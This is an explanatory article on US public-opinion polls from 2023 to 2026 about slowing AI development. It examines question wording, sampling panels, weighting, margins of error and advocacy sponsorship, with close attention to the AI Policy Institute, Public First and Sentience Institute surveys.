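# Survey support for slowing the pace of AI development, 2023 to 2026

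## What the polls ask and how they are taken

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked people, mostly in the United States, whether artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too fast and whether companies should develop it more slowly. In these polls, people who want slower or more careful development generally outnumber those who want it faster, but their share ranges from about a third of respondents to about four fifths. Opinion differs between years and between groups of the public, and the pollsters asked different questions of different samples.

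### Four kinds of question

The questions fall into four kinds: pace, direction, trade-offs, and support for a pause or a ban. Answers to different kinds are not interchangeable, though news reports often treat them as if they were.

A pace question asks people to judge the speed of AI development, as in this invented example, "Is AI developing too fast, too slowly, or at about the right speed?" The Sentience Institute, a research group, asked one in its AIMS survey in 2023 (*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*). The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press news agency and the research organisation NORC, asked another in September 2026 (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also covers views on the speed of AI.

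People who say AI is developing "too fast" are more likely to support a slowdown, but a pollster has to ask a further question to find out whether they do. Because the question doesn't specify a standard of comparison, they may mean that AI is moving faster than Congress can write laws or workers can retrain, and both problems have remedies other than slower AI. They may also think a slowdown is impossible. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reported that Americans want strong safeguards even though they see its development as inevitable. A person can also find the pace too fast and still want the United States to match it for fear of China.

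In March 2026 Quinnipiac University's polling institute asked 1,397 adults whether AI was developing faster than they had expected, less fast, or about as fast. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% answered "faster", 38% "about as fast" and 8% "not as fast". The question measures surprise rather than disapproval, since an enthusiast who had expected little would answer "faster" and a pessimist who had expected all of it would answer "about as fast". The party figures also suggest that the two differ. Democrats and Republicans were 7 points apart on this question, but 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too quickly in the AP-NORC poll six months later. The trend tables that Quinnipiac University (2026) published with the poll don't include the question, so there is no earlier reading to show whether people are becoming more surprised.

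In a direction question, pollsters ask whether companies should slow AI development down, speed it up, or keep to the current speed. They do not always offer the last answer, which is a middle option. AI Impacts, a research group that collected the polls of 2023, lists a question by the firm Public First that let people choose to continue at around the same pace. Without a middle option, the question is a forced choice, and people who are fairly content with the current speed must pick a side or say "not sure".

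A trade-off question names a drawback of faster or slower development, as in "Which matters more, that companies test AI thoroughly, even if it arrives later, or that it arrives soon, even if they skip some tests?" Answers depend heavily on which drawback the pollster names. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a choice between creating AI slowly and getting it right, even if that delays breakthroughs, and creating it quickly, even if that means mistakes. The two published shares add up to 100%, so nobody appears as undecided. According to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), Fox News offered voters a careful approach that manages risks to the country or a rapid one that keeps it ahead of countries like China. Here the drawback of caution is a possible loss of the lead over China, rather than delayed breakthroughs. Gallup's question about keeping safety rules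 even if AI develops more slowly is also a trade-off question.

The answer to a trade-off question also doesn't show whether the respondent approves of how AI is being developed now, because someone who thinks the companies are already careful can choose "careful" and want nothing to change.

Questions about a pause or a ban name a specific policy, such as "Would you support or oppose a law that stops companies from building more powerful AI systems for two years?" A slowdown means developing AI more slowly, a pause means stopping for a time, and a ban means prohibiting some kind of AI. People can support a slowdown but oppose a pause or a ban. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

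Pollsters' labels do not always match the definitions above. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy think tank, asked likely voters about an option called "Ban", which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe (*AI Toplines*, 2026). By the definitions above, that is closer to a pause, and it differs little from what the Future of Life Institute called an immediate pause until safety is proven.

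AIPI offered the same respondents a ban twice, each time against a different alternative. When the alternative was no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban, compared with 21% when it was mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models. Each figure is the share who prefer a ban to that particular alternative, not the overall level of support for a ban. The same limit applies to every trade-off question in which the less cautious option is unattractive.

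### Panels, weights and voters

Nobody can interview a whole country, so pollsters interview a sample, and they have two main ways of finding one online.

To build a probability panel, the pollster picks addresses at random from a list that covers nearly every household, usually the postal service's file of home addresses. The pollster then writes to the people who live there, inviting them to join and answer surveys from time to time, and nobody can volunteer. AP-NORC uses such a panel, called AmeriSpeak. Refusals are the weak point because, as Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* explains, the pollster knows each address's chance of selection but not the chance that the person selected will join. Pollsters can also select people at random for telephone surveys. Quinnipiac dials random numbers, and Fox News draws names from a national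 file of registered voters, as in the January 2026 poll behind Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026).

In an opt-in panel, the respondents sign themselves up. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, any adult living in the United States can join the company's panel and collect points worth a little money. YouGov then chooses whom to invite to each survey so that the group resembles the population in age, education, past vote and other traits. Opt-in sampling is quicker and cheaper than random recruitment, but less accurate on average in Pew's comparison. However, Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment is no longer a reliable sign of quality.

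However respondents are recruited, the sample never quite matches the population, so pollsters correct it by weighting. If college graduates make up 50% of a sample but 36% of the population, each graduate's answer counts as 0.72 of a person (36 divided by 50) and each non-graduate's as 1.28 (64 divided by 50). Real polls weight for several traits at once. CBS News (2026) and YouGov weighted their May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote.

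Weighting cannot correct for a trait that is not on the list of weighting variables, and that list does not include familiarity with AI. People who fill in online surveys for points may well be more comfortable with new technology than other people of the same age and schooling. It is hard to know how much this skews answers about the speed of AI development.

Polls also differ in whom they sample. AP-NORC and Quinnipiac sample all adults. The *Economist*/YouGov polls sample adult citizens, and the one described in Weimer's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) included 1,604 of them. Fox News interviews registered voters. AIPI's June 2026 sample consists of likely voters, a narrower group that pollsters identify with some guesswork. About a third of eligible Americans sit out presidential elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S.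 election polling in 2024* (2024), and people predict their own turnout badly. Limiting a sample to likely voters can also shift its political balance, since Democrats have historically done better among all registered voters than among likely voters, according to TIME's *How to Read Political Polls Like a Pro* (2024). A gap of a few points between a poll of adults and a poll of likely voters may therefore reflect who was sampled rather than a change in opinion.

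### The margin of sampling error

Two random samples of the same public will give slightly different results by luck alone. The margin of sampling error puts a range on that luck, usually at 95% confidence: if a pollster drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would land within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

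where *n* is the number of people interviewed, *p* is the share giving some answer, and 1.96 is the multiplier that goes with 95%. Pollsters usually set *p* at 0.5, where the margin is widest. For 1,000 people, 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 is 0.00025; the square root of that is about 0.0158; and 1.96 times that is 0.031. The margin is plus or minus 3.1 percentage points, so a result of 60% would mean somewhere between about 57% and 63%.

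Doubling the sample to 2,000 only reduces the margin to 2.2 points. The margin is much larger for small groups within the sample. For 200 respondents under 30, for example, it is 6.9 points, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. A comparison between two polls carries the error of both. With 1,000 people in each, the margin on the *difference* is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 60% to 63% from one year to the next could easily be noise.

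Weighting widens the margin of error because a few heavily weighted people can move the result. Statisticians call the increase in variance the design effect. For Quinnipiac's 1,397 interviews, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of 2.6 points, but the published margin is 3.3. Dividing the published margin by the simple one and squaring the result gives a design effect of about 1.6, so the poll is as precise as a simple random sample of around 900 people. By the same calculation, AP-NORC's poll of 2,140 adults, with a margin of 2.9 points, is as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 1,100.

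The margin of sampling error assumes random selection, and AAPOR states that it does not apply to opt-in polls. Opt-in pollsters still publish a similar-looking figure; YouGov gives about 4 points for 1,000 people. Since 2015, AAPOR has accepted such figures if the pollster describes the model behind them (AAPOR 2016). The figure then depends on assumptions about what other samples recruited in the same way would have looked like, according to Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates*.

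For either kind of sample, the margin of error doesn't include error from refusals, misunderstood questions or loaded wording. Pew Research Center estimates that the average total error of an election poll is nearly twice what the reported margin implies. An error of 6 points would still leave a clear majority if a poll found 75% support for slower development, but it could erase a majority of 53% or account for most of the apparent change between two years.

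### Who pays for the polls

Three sorts of organisation commission these polls, and each has its own reasons for choosing a wording.

Research centres such as Pew and university institutes such as Quinnipiac's mostly want figures they can compare with later ones. AAPOR (2022) gives the rule for such comparisons: "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure." These pollsters' questions tend to be short and rather bland, which makes comparison easier.

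News organisations want newsworthy results, and a forced choice is likely to produce a higher figure than a question with a middle option. This need not involve political slant. Fox News, for instance, has a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls together.

Advocacy groups want to show lawmakers that the public is behind them, and AIPI is open about this. When it launched in 2023 with a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, it announced that it would advocate guardrails and oversight (*Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 2023). A later AIPI release gave its core mission as "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI" (*Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*). That mission is in tension with AAPOR's guidance that surveys should not serve to produce predetermined results.

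A sponsor with a cause can influence results without falsifying anything, because it picks the questions. One AIPI question from June 2026 offered a choice between helping American companies develop AI quickly and reviewing advanced models before release. The review option listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure, while the other option mentioned no comparable benefit of speed. Another question asked people whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, and respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Sponsors may also decide which results the public sees, since YouGov lets its clients choose whether and how to publish. AIPI does publish its full question wordings, so anyone can check them.

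The table lists the main polls in the order they were taken or published. The *Economist*/YouGov entry is the poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Kind of question | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Public First, in AI Impacts | Direction, with middle option | US adults |
| 2023 | Sentience Institute, AIMS survey | Pace | US adults |
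| July 2023 | AIPI, with YouGov | Direction | 1,001 voters, opt-in panel |
| December 2023 | AIPI | Trade-off | 1,222 voters |
| 2025 | Gallup | Trade-off | US adults, probability panel |
| May 2025 | Axios, with Harris | Trade-off, forced choice | US adults |
| 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Slow, regulated development; pause | US adults |
| December 2025 | Fox News, in Balara | Trade-off, forced choice | Registered voters |
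| January 2026 | Fox News | Pace | 1,005 registered voters, random draw from voter file |
| 2026 | Pew Research Center | Pace | US adults, probability panel |
| May 2026 | *Economist*/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | Pace | US adult citizens, opt-in panel |
| June 2026 | AIPI | Trade-off; ban | 1,007 likely voters, web panels |
| September 2026 | CBS News | Direction | US adults |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC, in Labow | Pace | 2,140 US adults, probability panel |

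## The AI Policy Institute polls, 2023 to 2026

### The July 2023 survey

For AIPI's first poll, YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023. AIPI announced that 72% preferred slowing down the development of AI and 8% preferred speeding it up.

The 72% and 8% paired in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* probably come from different questions. In AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the group updated until January 2024, 72% of the voters chose "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence", and 12% chose "We should more quickly develop and deploy artificial intelligence". On another question, which respondents answered after reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". A 2024 article in TIME gives the 82% and 8% together.

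If AI Impacts copied the results correctly, 16% of the voters chose neither slowing down nor going faster, and the 20% who seem to be missing from AIPI's announcement do not match any actual group of respondents.

The same voters answered two blunter questions. They agreed by 62% to 26% that it would be "a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed", and favoured a legally enforced pause in advanced AI research by 49% to 25%. Support for the cautious answer ranged from 49% to 82% within one sample over four days, so neither a change in opinion nor a difference in sampling can explain the spread. Few people will argue against going "slowly and deliberately", whereas a legal pause is a specific commitment. Other pollsters found smaller shares that year. In the Public First survey, for example, where people could also choose the current pace, 33% wanted a slowdown.

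AIPI had an interest in finding high support for slowing AI development. Daniel Colson, its executive director, founded it to press for government rules against catastrophic risks from AI. When it published the July results, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion". It added that politicians had an incentive to support slowdown policies because a strong majority of voters did.

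### Later questions on speed and caution

In September 2023 YouGov polled another 1,118 voters for AIPI. According to AI Impacts, 71% preferred caution to reduce the risks of AI, and 29% preferred to avoid too much caution so as to see the benefits. The shares add up to 100%, so this was a forced choice, and it was more about attitudes to risk than the speed of development. The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports a similar choice from the same poll, in which 65% put keeping AI away from bad actors first and 22% put giving everyone its benefits first, leaving 13% who chose neither.

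After polling 1,222 voters on 13 December 2023, AIPI claimed "strong public support for a slowdown of AI research". None of the results it listed came from a question about whether research should slow down. In the closest result, voters agreed by 2 to 1 that the government should make sure companies don't go too fast, but a person can hold that view and still think no company is going too fast yet. AIPI also used the phrase "prioritizing safety over speed", based on the 64% who said the United States needs rules like those in the European Union's AI Act, with testing requirements for powerful general-purpose models.

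For *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* (March 2024), the AI Policy Institute asked 1,114 respondents about AI systems that had both a benefit and a danger. Respondents said whether private companies should develop each system freely, whether development should be slow, careful and regulated, or whether nobody should ever build it. Their answers depended heavily on the danger. For medical research that could also produce biological weapons, 60% chose slow development, 33% chose "never" and 7% chose free development. For a system that makes beautiful art but could also make child pornography, only 32% chose slow development, while 63% chose "never" and 5% chose free development. Low support for slow development can therefore mean that people want something stricter.

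The same respondents chose between a slower, controlled approach that keeps society safe and the freedom to use the technology as soon as possible. The slower approach was chosen by 91% of those who thought AI was uniquely powerful and 78% of those who thought it was like many other technologies and expected only modest changes from it. Such high support in the second group makes the question a weak test of how much anyone wants to slow AI down.

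In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* of 3 May 2024, the same 1,053 people answered two differently worded questions about the speed of AI progress. When asked whether progress should be going faster or slower, with no other answer on offer, 83% said slower. A few questions earlier, only 50% had agreed that it would be a good thing if AI progress was stopped or significantly slowed, while 33% disagreed and 17% were not sure. So at least 33% of the sample (83 minus 50) said "slower" without agreeing that a stop or a significant slowdown would be good. Some of them may have wanted a mild slowdown, and others may have been content with the current speed and picked the answer they disliked less.

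AIPI polled twice more in June 2024. From 1 to 5 June it asked 1,481 voters about four approaches, ranging from pausing the technology to letting companies develop it freely. According to the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, 80% preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying new models before release, and 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. AIPI described the question as a forced choice, but the two shares total 104%, so they cannot both come from voters choosing only one of the four approaches.

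Later that month AIPI asked 1,040 Americans about competition with China. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach included a security benefit, preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. A more demanding policy in the same poll had less support. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, while 23% wanted it to build such systems as fast as possible.

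Colson concluded from the June results that voters don't see stopping AI as an option but don't want to give companies free rein either, and that most want "some third way". AIPI's later questionnaires focused more on that third way than on speed.

### Whether the 2023 question ever returned

AIPI did not repeat its July 2023 direction question in its questionnaires of May 2024, January 2025, January 2026 or June 2026, and it worded its other questions on caution differently. Its polls therefore cannot show whether support for a slowdown has risen or fallen from the 72% recorded in July 2023.

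AIPI repeated one statement about speed word for word. Agreement that it would be good if AI progress was "stopped or significantly slowed" fell from 62% in July 2023 to 50% in May 2024, and disagreement rose from 26% to 33%. The margin of error on the difference between the two polls is about 6 points, so the drop is too large for chance alone. But AIPI had also moved from YouGov's panel to a different online sample and changed the weighting. The newer sample needed heavy correction. Its published margin of error was 4.9 points, which makes its 1,053 interviews about as precise as a simple random sample of 400.

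Responses to other repeated statements don't show whether opinion or the sample had changed. The share who said they felt afraid of AI fell only from 55% to 53%, which suggests that the new respondents were not simply more relaxed about it. The share who said tech executives can't be trusted to regulate themselves fell from 82% to 73%, mostly because more people answered "not sure". Support for a drastic slowdown may have fallen in those ten months, but two polls with different samples are weak evidence of a decline.

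### Standards, a ban or no regulation

In January 2025 AIPI began asking people to choose between pairs of policies, drawn from a set of three:

- **No regulation.** Users are responsible for any illegal activity, and the companies that make AI models face no additional rules.
- **Mandatory standards.** Companies must build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, for example to stop anyone from using them to make bioweapons.
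- **A temporary ban.** Nobody may build systems more powerful than today's until research has shown that they would be safe.

The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) covers 1,228 respondents. For its *Generic Toplines* (2026), the institute put the three choices to 2,830 likely voters in January 2026. It put them to another 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The June respondents came from opt-in panels that the company Cint supplies through its exchange. The table gives the results in per cent.

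| Choice | January 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards / no regulation / not sure | 73 / 7 / 20 | 81 / 8 / 11 | 78 / 8 / 14 |
| Standards / ban / not sure | 58 / 20 / 22 | 64 / 22 / 14 | 66 / 21 / 13 |
| Ban / no regulation / not sure | 48 / 18 / 34 | 62 / 20 / 18 | 63 / 17 / 19 |

In June 2026, at least 42% of the sample (63 minus 21) preferred the ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to standards. For them, choosing the ban was a way to reject an unregulated industry, and they did not favor it when a milder way was available. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also says that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative" more than a call for prohibition.

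AIPI found the same pattern when it asked about data centres. 57% preferred a ban on all new data centres to a local data centre with no AI-specific rules. When the local data centre came with rules on safety, security, transparency and job protection, 38% preferred the ban and 47% accepted the data centre. AIPI worded the ban identically both times, so the 19-point drop comes from the change in the alternative.

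Mandatory standards could also slow AI development if companies have to hold models back until they meet them, so the 66% to 21% result doesn't necessarily mean that respondents opposed slowing it down. AIPI's description of the standards didn't mention speed. The 66% may include people who expect the rules to delay new models and welcome that, as well as people who expect no delay.

The repeated choices are the closest thing AIPI has to a trend. Between January and June 2026 the wording was almost identical, and none of the three results moved by more than the margin of error. The comparison with January 2025 is looser because the ban then applied to "larger" rather than "more powerful" systems, and the standards included a government board certifying each model before release. Support for the ban over no regulation rose from 48% to 62% between January 2025 and January 2026. Over the same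 period "not sure" fell by 16 points and support for no regulation also rose slightly, so the increase may not mean that opinion hardened. Among people who picked a side, the ban's share was 73% in January 2025, 76% in January 2026 and 79% in June 2026. Its share against standards stayed at about a quarter throughout.

Meanwhile, AIPI had started sampling likely voters and giving less weight to respondents who failed attention checks. Both steps could reduce the number of people who answer "not sure", so public opinion may have changed less than the percentages in the table.

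These preferences have varied less than AIPI respondents' general feelings about AI. The share more concerned than excited about AI was 62% in July 2023, 58% in May 2024 and 50% in January 2025. It rose to 65% in January 2026, after AIPI had added the words "about the risks" to the question, and fell to 56% in June with the same wording.

### Eight questions about oversight

Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions in the June 2026 survey. AI Policy Institute researchers cited this as evidence that a majority still supports oversight when the framing changes. Five of the questions were forced choices, and three asked about a single proposal. The last column of the table shows whether respondents read, just before answering, that oversight or regulation could slow AI innovation or development.

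| Question | For oversight | Other side | Slower AI named as a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | No |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Yes |
| Safety review or helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% | Only implied |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Yes |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | No |
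| Executive order on formal safety review | 65% | 19% | Yes |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | No |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Yes |

The questions differ in the policies they describe as well as in their wording, so the range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, and the eight results don't all measure the same opinion. For example, people may want companies to test their models but not trust the government to do it.

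In the four questions that named slower AI development as a downside of oversight, between 59% and 71% of respondents still chose oversight. This is better evidence that people would accept a slowdown than the 78% figure, which came from a question that mentioned no downside. It doesn't show that people want slower AI development, because respondents may have doubted the critics' warning or accepted some delay in exchange for safety.

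### The objection that an advocate wrote the questions

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) designed the June 2026 questionnaire itself, and a critic can object that an organisation campaigning for caution will write questions that favour caution. AIPI staff answer that they publish the complete wording, paired each option with its strongest objection, and included no questions meant to push respondents towards a view.

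The published questionnaire only partly supports the last two claims. The questions about individual proposals do include critics' arguments. For instance, before answering a question about national security tests, respondents read that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow down American AI development.

But the three choices between standards, a ban and no regulation, which AIPI treats as central to the survey, contain no such objections. In AIPI's published wording, the case for standards includes preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control. Respondents read nothing about the possible drawbacks of standards or the possible benefits of no regulation. The 78% to 8% result therefore shows that few voters want AI companies to face no rules, but it is weak evidence of how much regulation they would accept if it had drawbacks.

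Some other questions are even more one-sided. AIPI told respondents that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems as they become more powerful, and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, then asked whether they agreed. 84% agreed and 7% disagreed. A person who doubts the risk but sees no harm in Congress looking into it has no suitable answer, and agreeing is the easiest choice.

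AIPI also points to a check from 2023, when it paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions with identical wording and got similar results. This suggests that AIPI's respondents were not unusually worried about AI. The objection about wording remains, because a slanted question would skew both samples similarly.

A harder test of support would name the costs that opponents of regulation care about most. AIPI came close in June 2026, when it asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards. Respondents read that such agreements could slow progress while adversaries like China continued without restrictions. They also read opponents' warning that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed, and was lower than for any of the eight oversight questions. Because respondents read both arguments, the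 one about China may not account for the whole difference.

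## Surveys of 2023 that found smaller shares

In July 2023, 72% of voters polled by AIPI chose to slow AI down. Four months earlier, only 33% of adults had chosen a slowdown in a poll by the British firm Public First. In a Sentience Institute survey of adults between May and July, 49% thought AI was developing too fast. The Public First and Sentience Institute surveys both let people say that the current speed was all right, and between 30% and 39% of respondents did.

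### Public First's middle option

Public First (2023) interviewed 2,052 US adults online from 8 to 19 March 2023 and weighted the sample by age, gender, race, education and state. Respondents picked the statement closest to their view from three that each began "Given the potential risks and benefits from advanced AI".

| Rest of the statement | Share |
|---|---|
| "we should look to accelerate development of this technology" | 11% |
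| we should continue developing it "around the same pace as we do now" | 39% |
| "we should look to slow the development of this technology" | 33% |
| Don't know | 16% |

Half of Public First's respondents wanted AI to develop at the current pace or faster, but those who wanted it slower outnumbered those who wanted it faster by three to one. Both sides can therefore cite the poll. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists it under the claim that "Most people prefer slowing AI progress to accelerating it". That is true only if you exclude the 55% who chose the current pace or didn't know.

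Dropping the middle option from Public First's question could have raised support for slowing from a third to a clear majority without anyone changing their mind. If the 39% who chose that option had split three to one in favor of slowing, like the people who took a side, about 62% would have supported slowing and about 21% acceleration. Nobody knows how they would have split, and people who are content with the current pace may be less worried than the rest.

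No group in the published tables had a majority in favor of slowing AI development. Republicans came closest, at 43%, compared with 33% of independents and 29% of Democrats.

More respondents felt positive about AI (39%) than negative (20%), according to Public First's own write-up, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023). In the tables, 32% expected advanced AI to make society safer and 23% expected it to make society less safe. Since 33% wanted slower development, at least 10% of the sample wanted it without expecting AI to make society less safe. Jobs may be part of the reason, since 53% thought AI would increase unemployment.

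On a scale from 1 (a very bad idea) to 7 (a very good idea), 24% of respondents rated a ban on new AI research at 5 or above, and 48% rated it at 3 or below.

The question about speed came near the end of a very long questionnaire, just after respondents had picked the most important benefits and risks of advanced AI. The published table lists unemployment, dangerous military robots and an AI takeover as benefits. Either the table is mislabelled or respondents read a list of harms twice. Reading it twice would more likely have raised support for slowing AI development than lowered it, so the mistake is a poor explanation for the low figure.

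The survey's date is a better explanation for the gap between its 33% and AIPI's 72%. OpenAI released GPT-4 during the fieldwork, and Public First finished interviewing days before the Future of Life Institute's open letter put a six-month pause in the news. Some of the gap may be a real change of opinion over the spring and early summer.

Public First also asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and 42% said faster, 35% said at about the speed they'd expected and 6% said slower. When Quinnipiac asked a similar question in March 2026, the shares were 51%, 38% and 8%. But 17% of Public First's respondents gave none of these answers, compared with 3% of Quinnipiac's. Among people who gave one, the share who said faster was 51% in 2023 and 53% in 2026. The comparison is rough because one poll was done online and the other by telephone, but it suggests that Americans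 were hardly more surprised after three more years of AI progress.

### The Sentience Institute's pace question

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey mostly measures how people regard AI systems that might have feelings. From May to July 2023, the institute added a one-time supplement on AI risk and regulation, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). The researchers recruited 1,099 US adults through Ipsos, Dynata, Disqo and other panels and weighted the sample to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

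Asked "What do you think about the pace of AI development?", 49% of respondents said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were not sure. The Sentience Institute puts the margin of error at about 3 points, so the share of the public who thought it was too fast could be slightly more or slightly less than half.

The 16-point gap between the two results may be partly due to the months between them and partly to wording, since it is easier to call the pace too fast than to agree with Public First's statement that "we should look to slow" the technology.

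The large "not sure" group also affects comparisons with later polls. Without it, the AIMS figures become 60% too fast, 37% fine and 3% too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports corresponding figures of 64%, 27% and 8% for AP-NORC's September 2026 question about pace, which almost everyone answered. The apparent rise in "too fast" answers from 49% to 64% is mostly due to the difference in how many people said they were unsure.

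### Agreeing to slow AI down

The same AIMS respondents agreed or disagreed with three statements about slowing AI:

- "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development." 71% agreed.
- "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." 71% agreed.
- "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development." 37% agreed.

These percentages exclude people with no opinion, whereas the 49% on the pace question is a share of the whole sample. If one person in five had no opinion, for example, 71% of the rest would be 57% of the whole sample.

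The two statements about regulation are opposites, yet 71% agreed that they supported it and 37% agreed that they opposed it, which adds up to 108%. If the same people had opinions on both, at least 8% agreed with both, perhaps because some misread "oppose" and others agreed out of habit. Either way, 71% is too high. If 37% oppose the regulation, 63% support it, so a fair estimate for people with an opinion is between 63% and 71%. That is still a majority, but they may have been agreeing with regulation as much as with slower AI, because the statement contains both.

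Pauketat and colleagues conclude that people want slower development "without stopping development altogether", but their results don't fit this conclusion well. Among people with an opinion, 63% agreed with banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, and 64% agreed with a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. Respondents may have wanted to stop the most advanced AI and slow the rest, or they may have agreed too readily with these statements as well.

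The supplement also covered a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", which 69% of the whole sample supported. At least 20% (69 minus 49) therefore supported a pause without having said that AI was moving too fast. Perhaps they weren't sure about the speed but saw little harm in six months of caution. The questions about a pause also mentioned the open letter, which gave people a reason for supporting one, while the question about pace gave no such reason.

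### What AIMS repeated

The main AIMS waves of 2021, 2023 and 2024 are about sentient AI rather than the speed of development, so they don't show how the 49% or the 71% changed over time. The closest repeated item measures support for a ban on developing sentient AI, again among people with an opinion, but it is a poor substitute because someone can oppose sentient AI and still want faster AI development.

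| AIMS survey | Dates | Respondents | Support for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main wave | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 58% |
| Main wave | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 62% |
| Supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 70% |
| Main wave | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 66% |
| Main wave, Prolific sample | November–December 2024 | 1,510 | 57% |

Support rose by 8 points in three years across the three main waves, more than sampling error alone would usually produce. Most attitudes moved less. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports nine statistically significant changes in 93 comparisons between 2021 and 2023. People felt more threatened by AI after the release of ChatGPT, but the rise in support for the ban was not among the nine.

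The supplement's 70% is eight points higher than the 62% from the main wave a few weeks earlier. Opinion may have shifted in between, but the questionnaires also differed. The main survey places the item among moral questions about how to treat sentient AI, while the supplement placed it among questions about safety and human extinction. Those questions may also have raised the share who called the pace of AI too fast, though Pauketat and colleagues shuffled the order of the early topics, so some people would have reached the pace question before the questions on extinction.

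In 2024 the institute ran the survey on a second sample, drawn from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. Support for the ban was 9 points lower there than among the usual panel respondents. The Prolific respondents were more familiar with AI (64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the panel respondents) and saw less risk in it. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) tried to explain the gap through age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI. The traits in their model accounted for about 8% of the difference between the samples on an index of caution towards sentient AI, so weighting by those traits would not have removed it.

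Changing the recruitment website therefore moved the result more than the passage of three years did. This effect is far too small to explain the whole gap between Public First and AIPI, but online polls can differ by 5 or 10 points without any change in public opinion.

Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the Sentience Institute ran another wave and another supplement in 2025, but the summary gives no results from either. Researchers still use the 2023 answers. For example, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses the 2023 supplement as a baseline for studying how trust and perceived risk relate to support for regulation.

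### Two arguments side by side

Other pollsters in 2023 asked people to choose between two positions, each supported by an argument or a danger. In a test by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, listed by AI Impacts, 56% agreed with a message in favour of slowing AI and 35% with a message against it. There was no middle option, so people who liked the current pace could reject both messages, as up to 9% seem to have done, but the message against slowing was closer to their view.

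If that were the only difference between the two polls, the message against slowing should have done better than 35%, since half of Public First's sample had chosen the current pace or acceleration. The argument for slowing may have persuaded some people with those views. A message test measures how persuasive the two messages are as well as what people already thought, so rewording one message can change the result.

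Ipsos asked which was the bigger risk, and 75% chose "Unchecked development of AI" while 21% chose "Government regulation slowing down the development of AI". "Unchecked" describes AI without any oversight, which hardly anyone defends, and a person who wants fast development with safety tests could easily choose it as the bigger risk. The question mentions slower AI only as a danger of regulation. So the 21% fear that danger more than a lack of control, and not all of the 75% want AI to slow down.

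AI Impacts warns that Public First and Data for Progress may have agendas, as AIPI does. If they do, the three groups' agendas did not all influence the results in the same direction.

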